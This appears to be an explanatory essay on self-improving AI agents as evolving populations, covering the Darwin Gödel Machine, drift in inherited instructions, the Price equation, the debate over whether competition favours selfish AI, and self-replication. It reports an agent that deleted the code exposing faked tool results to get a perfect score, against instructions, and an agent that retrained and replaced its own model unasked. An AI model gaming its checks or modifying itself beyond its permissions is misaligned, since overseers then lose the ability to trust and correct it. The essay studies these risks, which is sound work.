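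An agent can also reject a bad edit before making it. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict what a proposed change will do. With its help, the share of offspring that solved at least four of ten preliminary tasks rose from 5% to 45% in a typical run. Random mutation has no such filter, so each failed change uses up an offspring.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

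The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that codes well will also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak connection between the two abilities. Some high-scoring agents had poor descendants, and some mediocre ones had descendants that kept improving.

Their system therefore rates an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants, which is close to measuring evolvability directly. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its three offspring pass 2 of 10 each. Agent B passes only 4, but its three offspring pass 6 each. A's family has passed 12 of 40 tests, or 30%, and B's has passed 22 of 40, or 55%, so the system will usually breed from B.

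The pooled rating correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Ratings based on an agent's own score had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44. The best agent that Wang and colleagues produced this way solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two-task difference could be luck, but the new system also used less than half the computing time.

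Outside coding, an agent's current results may be an even worse guide to how much it will improve, because getting better at a task such as writing poetry does not in itself make an agent better at editing its own program. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested whether existing selection signals identify the agent that will improve most. It reports that they did so more than 55% of the time on coding tasks, but less often than random choice on general tasks.

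In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that generates improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. The agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped. The researchers then took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and tested them on a new task, grading mathematics solutions. These agents were still good at producing better agents. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure they had inherited, so a lineage can pass on a better way of changing itself.

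It is unclear how far self-revision can go. *Hyperagents* tested it only on fixed sets of tasks, and in the main experiments agents could not alter the scoring or how parents were chosen. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) recommends running an old and a new improver from the same starting point, and describes cases where this gave mixed results. One program that had improved its own improvement procedure did better with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. In another comparison, between an evolved improver and a human-designed one, one finished at 0.782 and the other at 0.780, which does not establish which is better. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude from a survey that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that nobody has shown that improvement reliably accelerates.

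### Instructions and notes that pass from version to version

Agents also inherit text, such as prompts, instructions and notes about earlier work. Damaged text is harder to catch than damaged code, because the agent can usually still follow it.

Text can lose content quickly if a model rewrites all of it every time. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, about 61% of the details remain after 50 rewrites, and if the chance is 95%, only about 8% remain. In 2025 Qizheng Zhang and colleagues described a more sudden loss in an agent that rewrote its whole memory as it worked. In a single step the memory shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no accumulated memory. Their remedy was to add and edit separate entries and leave the rest of the text alone, so that untouched entries can be copied exactly.

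Rewriting can also make different texts more alike. In 2024 Jérémy Perez and colleagues arranged language models in chains, each working from the previous model's text. Properties such as toxicity and positivity tended to move towards typical levels that depended on the model and the instructions. The shift was stronger when the instructions were looser, and stronger for toxicity than for length. This is behavioural drift without selection, and because it has a direction, it doesn't average out over many lineages as genetic drift does. It can level off once texts reach the typical form.

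Outside feedback can counteract such losses, though it helps less than one might expect. In experiments by He, small language models revised their own instructions after a mistake. Seeing the question it had got wrong, rather than another from the same category, made one model 20 percentage points more likely to answer that question correctly after the revision. A second model gained 7 points, which could have been chance. But correcting the mistake often didn't improve accuracy on new questions. Revision raised the overall score when He had planted a bad rule that caused many failures. If the instructions were already sound, revisions aimed at a mistake tended to lower the score, mostly because the model rewrote the line that controlled the length and format of its answers.

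Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review studies in which models revised their work without outside feedback, and the revisions stopped helping after a few rounds or made answers worse. They suggest that lasting self-improvement requires crossing something like von Neumann's complexity threshold, and that a system would need an adequate description of itself to do so. A coding agent has a complete description of its software but no usable description of its underlying model. The threshold is a hypothesis, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used outside tests to improve without crossing it.

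These experiments cover only short series of revisions. The longest series in He's experiments had eight steps, far too few to show what happens to inherited instructions over hundreds of generations.

### An agent that replaced its own model

In all these systems, people set up the self-revision on purpose. The security company Irregular reported in September 2026 that an agent can also start revising itself without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments in which the same language model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application was giving wrong answers, and the researchers asked the agent to make it work.

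The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service, though nobody had told it to train or replace anything. Because the agent itself ran on that model, this ordinary repair acted like a mutation that every later instance of the agent inherited.

Irregular had given the agent access to the weights, the training tools and the means to install a new model, so this is evidence about what agents do with such access. Agents proposed training more often when the tools were readily available, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task hinted at it, but were less reliable at completing the whole replacement.

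Irregular showed that, besides learning the repair, the altered model could absorb sensitive information during training and repeat it later without access to the source. In one experiment, the training also removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Testing whether the application now gave correct answers would not have revealed either change.

### What tests miss

Testing removes much of the limit that fragility would place on a lineage. A broken offspring uses some computing time and is then discarded, while its parent stays in the archive and can produce another. But testing removes only the faults it detects. An agent that codes well but has lost a safeguard will pass a coding test, and its descendants will inherit the loss. Better repair could make this problem worse, because more altered agents would survive to pass on their other changes.

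Agents that do the same job can differ a great deal in ways their scores may not show. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares coding agents given different values. On one task, finding formulas that fit data, agents with a prompt favouring openness wrote programs of about 2,000 lines, while those with a prompt favouring conservation wrote about 900, though both groups ran a similar number of evaluations. If a lineage's inherited prompt changed from one set of values to the other, its agents might still work but build quite different software.

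Selection can also favour agents that defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in which the language model claimed to have used a tool and made up the result. The software added markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool, and a checking program treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of faked tool output. After two modifications in its lineage, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still make up results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

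An obvious remedy is to test behaviour as well as ability, and the same experiment gives some support for this. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by removing invented tool results from the text. Including a safety property in the score can therefore lead a lineage to improve on that property. Hiding the checking program from the agents made cheating less common, though the agent that deleted the markers had never seen the program. The archive also recorded every change, so the researchers could find out how that agent had got its score.

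Rare behaviour is much harder to test for. If an agent misbehaves on one task in a thousand, a test of 60 tasks will miss it about 94% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it requires testing each offspring on about 3,000 tasks. A fault that appears only in situations the test doesn't include will go undetected however many tasks there are.

Researchers are trying to get round this by examining what happens inside a model. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work by Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that these oracles do significantly worse when there is no safe base model and they must be built from the suspect model itself. Developers of a lineage could keep an early, trusted version to build the oracle from. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether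 an oracle trained on an early version can still audit a later one.

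## What can be predicted about a population of AI copies

How common an agent's faults will be ten generations later depends on how many copies each kind of agent leaves and how the copies differ from their parents, so a test of a single agent can't predict it.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two causes of change. Give each agent a number *z* for some trait, such as how often it flatters its users. Let *w* be the number of copies it leaves, and *d* the average difference in the trait between those copies and the agent itself. If *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* over all the parents, the average trait changes in one generation by

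Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*wd*)/*W*.

The first term measures selection. Its covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term measures change during copying. E(*wd*) is the average of *w* times *d*, so a parent with many copies counts for more than a parent with few.

Suppose that 10 of 100 agents flatter their users. A flatterer has *z* = 1, any other agent has *z* = 0, and *Z* is the share of flatterers. Each flatterer leaves three copies and each of the others leaves two. The next generation has 30 flatterers among 210 agents, so their share rises from 10% to 14.3%. In the equation, the covariance is 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.09, and dividing it by the average of 2.1 copies gives the rise of 4.3 percentage points. If 5% of the flatterers' copies lose the habit, the second term subtracts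 0.7 points and the share rises to 13.6% instead.

If these numbers held for many generations, the share of flatterers would level off at 85%, where losses in copying cancel the gains from selection. Eigen's error threshold for a trait with a 1.5-fold advantage is one third, so if more than a third of flatterers' copies lost the habit in each generation, it would die out, even if flatterers were still copied more often than the others.

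Copying can also make a trait more common without any selection. Suppose every agent leaves two copies, and 5% of the copies of non-flatterers become flatterers. The share of flatterers then rises from 10% to 14.5%, almost the same result as in the earlier example with selection. An observer who knew only the two shares could easily mistake one cause for the other. To tell them apart, the observer would need a record of which agent descends from which.

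The first term also includes traits that spread because they are correlated with a selected trait. If the agents that write the best code also flatter more, a developer who selects for good code will unintentionally make flattery more common.

The equation is true of any population by definition, so it can't predict anything without numbers. Numbers from one generation may not hold in the next. In Tierra, parasites multiplied while most of their neighbours were easy to exploit, but then resistant hosts evolved. The equation also deals only with averages. If flatterers left 0.9 copies each and the others 0.6, the share of flatterers would again rise to 14.3%, but the population would shrink from 100 to 63.

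### What a forecast needs

Forecasting both the size and the make-up of a population requires at least seven quantities. Researchers have measured some of them for AI systems, mostly in small experiments.

| Quantity | What it affects | What is known for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per parent | Whether the population can replace its losses | About 24 in Hintze's population, where a computing budget set the limit; unknown for agents outside experiments |
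| Copy fidelity | How many offspring differ from their parent | Practically 100% for copied files; 5.5% rising to 92% in Hintze's population |
| Share of changed copies that are viable | How much variation selection can use | 0 of 17 for Hintze's simplest replicator; 51.3% of all offspring in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Size of the changes' effects | How fast selection works, and how fast damage builds up | An average gain of 1.1 points per edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine, with a standard deviation of 7.2; little is known about slight damage over many generations |
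| Population size | How much chance matters | 100 in Hintze's experiments and 1,000 in Shvartzman and Ram's |
| Limits on computing power | When growth stops, and what copies compete for | Researchers set them in experiments; elsewhere they depend on prices, security and whoever owns the machines |
| Who or what selects | Which traits spread | Researchers choose the rule in experiments; for products, it is a mixture of developers, customers and regulators |

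The first three rows determine whether a lineage can persist, because each parent must leave more than one viable offspring on average. But the figures come from different systems, so we can't combine them. For example, we can't infer how well a large model tolerates changes to its weights from the fidelity of a network that writes out 1,791 bytes from memory. A usable forecast would need all seven quantities for the same system.

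Even with all seven, a forecaster could give only probabilities. Suppose only 100 of the 210 copies in the example can be run, and they are chosen at random. The expected number of flatterers is then 14, but anything from 9 to 19 would be unsurprising. A trait that starts in a single agent is much less predictable. If that agent and each of its descendants make three copies, and each copy has an even chance of being run, the line will eventually die out about 24% of the time, despite a 50% advantage over its competitors.

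Rana and Singh want regulators to set measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. Judging from the table, regulators would first have to commission most of the measurements.

### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

The last row of the table is the subject of a debate that began before anyone had made most of these measurements. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish. His argument goes roughly like this:

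1. AI systems will differ from one another, new versions will resemble older ones, and some will spread more than others. Lewontin's three conditions therefore hold.
2. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will adopt the most effective agents and drop human checks that slow them down.
3. Agents with weaker constraints have more options. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes more.
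4. Such agents will therefore spread. If some developers build altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete it.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system propagate, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, gives as examples an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless, and one that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret. This definition is broad enough to include much ordinary commercial software, so evidence that selfish systems spread would not show that they would resist being switched off.

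Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve fast, because the amount of evolution depends on the number of generations, and millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. A simple calculation supports this if generations are short. A variant with a 1% advantage needs about 1,400 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population, which takes two months at one generation an hour. But Hintze needed about two days to train his best taught child, and at that pace the same change would take over seven years.

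### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people often leaves no puppies. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

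They focus on who controls reproduction. They expect developers to weed out AI systems that seem power-hungry or deceitful, because so far people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. But breeding doesn't guarantee safety in their view, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

In terms of the Price equation, the two sides disagree about the sign of the covariance between selfishness and the number of copies. Breeders can make it negative without catching every selfish agent. If selfish agents would otherwise leave three copies for every two that the others leave, a test that removes more than a third of the selfish copies in each generation will make the trait decline. But the testing has to continue, because the trait will start to spread again if it stops. The test also fails if selfish agents behave well whenever someone tests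 them, because it then removes none of their copies.

Boudry and Friederich answer this objection by arguing that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. For natural selection to be responsible, agents would have to become a little more selfish in each generation without the designers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

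Their reply holds when a harmful trait builds up slowly under attentive breeders, but such a trait can also appear quickly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the markers that exposed made-up tool results. People had set the selection rule, but it rewarded an agent that defeated the rule's purpose, which shows that people can control how agents reproduce without controlling which traits are passed on. The case doesn't show selfishness evolving, because the agent had no evident interest in its own survival.

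Market competition is harder to describe as breeding, because no single breeder is in charge. Boudry and Friederich point out that commercial aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, since passengers wanted safe flights and regulators punished failures. They admit that AI has far more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and that its developers don't understand its inner workings. They answer that wide use also brings more kinds of testing, and that farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing any genetics. But they also mention that some of those crops unexpectedly turned poisonous, which shows that breeding by trial and error can produce dangerous traits nobody selected for.

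Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and competed for resources while copying themselves, selfish and dominant systems could evolve and would be a grave danger. They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make Hendrycks's argument less relevant, but it would not make the systems safer for people.

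### The dispute over evolvable AI

The 2026 exchange between Müller, Steels and Szathmáry and their critics is largely about how close that situation is. In the abstract quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the three define evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". This covers more than a model's weights. For example, if an agent's instructions include a rule for learning from mistakes, and its offspring inherit a changed version of that rule, the learning rule has mutated.

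Müller and colleagues recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under centralized human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this control must be "absolute and complete". In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

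Boudry repeated the argument about breeding in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and wrote that Müller and colleagues appear to agree with it. If so, they disagree mostly about how soon people might lose that control and how much to spend on keeping it. Measurements of fragility could narrow the disagreement about timing, but how much to spend also depends on how much risk people will accept.

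Counting AI systems separately from the people who use them may also be a mistake. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on whether humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual", as separate cells once combined into complex ones. If companies and their AI agents grew or failed together, the Price equation would apply to each company and its agents as a single unit. An agent that copied itself quickly within its company could then still lose ground if it harmed the company.

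### Family trees of public models

AI lineages already exist on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers often start from someone else's model and record which one they used. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One small tree begins with an IBM model that had 18 children. Five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantizations, copies with rounded weights that take up less memory. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, but the tree grew to 147 models in five generations.

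Laufer and colleagues used each model's descriptive labels in place of DNA. These labels include its task, languages and licence (the terms on which others may use it). They also examined model cards, which are documents in which developers explain their models.

| Trait | Amount of change from parent to child | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 15% of children had a different one | From commercial or restrictive terms to more open ones |
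| Task | 23% of children had a different one | From extracting basic features, through translating and generating text, to classification and reinforcement learning |
| Languages | Children usually listed far fewer | From many languages to English |
| Model card | About half as long on average | Towards templates and automatically generated text |

Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and two children of the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If a model had 100 traits and each child changed ten of them at random, a child would share 90 traits with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same way.

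The licences show the same one-way pattern. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. An order chosen to fit the data would match somewhat more than half of the changes even if they were random, but 84% is too high for this fitting to be the main explanation.

These figures compare children with their own parents, so they belong to the second term of the Price equation and don't show whether models with open licences leave more descendants. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits push the changes in one direction. This is behavioural drift in the broad sense, but it comes mostly from choices people make when they adapt a model.

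This partly supports both sides of the debate. People did all the copying, and the changes were fast and directed, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But some of the changes weakened safeguards. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts harmful uses, but developers most often replaced it with licences that have no such restrictions, in some cases apparently breaking its terms. Documentation also became thinner. Thousands of separate decisions removed these protections across the whole website, probably without anyone intending that overall result.

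The labels are a poor substitute for an inherited description. A developer can change a licence without changing the model, or retrain a model without changing any labels. Laufer and colleagues didn't examine weights, so their mutation rates don't measure how many changes to a model are harmful. They also relied on developers to record family relationships. Two sizes of a company's model count as unrelated if the company released them separately, and changes to the website's forms can look like changes in the models.

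Most of the lineages are also short. The data include 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned child, but only 40,922 chains that continue to a grandchild, so about four in five fine-tuned models descend directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent. A few lineages reach nearly 40 generations, but the data provide little evidence about changes that accumulate over hundreds of generations.

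A count of 1.86 million models also overstates how many models matter as parents. A few popular models have very many descendants, while quantizations and adapters rarely have any. Chance and individual decisions therefore matter more than the population's size suggests. For example, one developer's decision about a popular base model can affect thousands of later models.

### Spread without evolution

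The models on Hugging Face spread because people copy them. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, but were improving rapidly. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman concluded from simplified tests at the AI company Anthropic that small models may be only months away from replicating on their own. They expect such replicators to be hard to shut down but possibly slow, doubling in number over days.

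Spread and evolution are separate risks. If a replicator doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two months, and every copy could be identical to the original. Fragility would not slow this spread, because exact copying produces no broken variants. Conversely, a laboratory can evolve agents for many generations without any of them leaving its computers.

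Hintze thought the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because such models need so much storage and computing power. He acknowledged that better hardware and algorithms might change this. Zhou and Freeman's result makes his argument less reassuring for small models, which need less storage and computing power.

The two risks also call for different precautions. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports Anthropic's advice to make systems harder for replicators to spread through and to prepare for a world where they persist. A checksum could keep the copies identical, but it would not slow their spread. Identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a defence that works against one should work against the others in similar circumstances. A population that passed on useful changes might evolve ways around it. Limiting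 the number of copies reduces both risks, because fewer copies also means fewer mutations.

The next table gives the most likely outcome for four ways of making copies, if nobody stops or redirects the population. The forecast for exact copying is the most reliable because it follows from how computers copy files. The forecast for tested revision is the least reliable because it depends on what the tests measure and whether agents can change the tests.

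| How the copies arise | Likely effect on numbers | Likely change over generations | What could change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying of the weights and other files | Growth until computing power runs out or defences stop it | None within a lineage; in a mixed population, the type that copies itself fastest takes over | Someone fine-tunes a copy, or agents start saving notes that their offspring inherit |
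| Blind mutation of the description | Growth if each parent leaves more than one viable offspring on average; otherwise extinction | Copying becomes more accurate and change slows down; traits that selection ignores decay | A description that tolerates errors, or a rule that rewards speed without checking that offspring work |
| Teaching a new network | Slow growth, because each copy needs costly training | Knowledge is lost and behaviour shifts towards what is easiest to learn | Much more training, or a steady supply of human data |
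| Revision followed by tests | Growth as far as the available computing power allows, since the tests remove broken offspring | Tested abilities improve, at least for a while; untested traits can change unnoticed | Tests that also cover safety, or agents that learn to defeat the tests |
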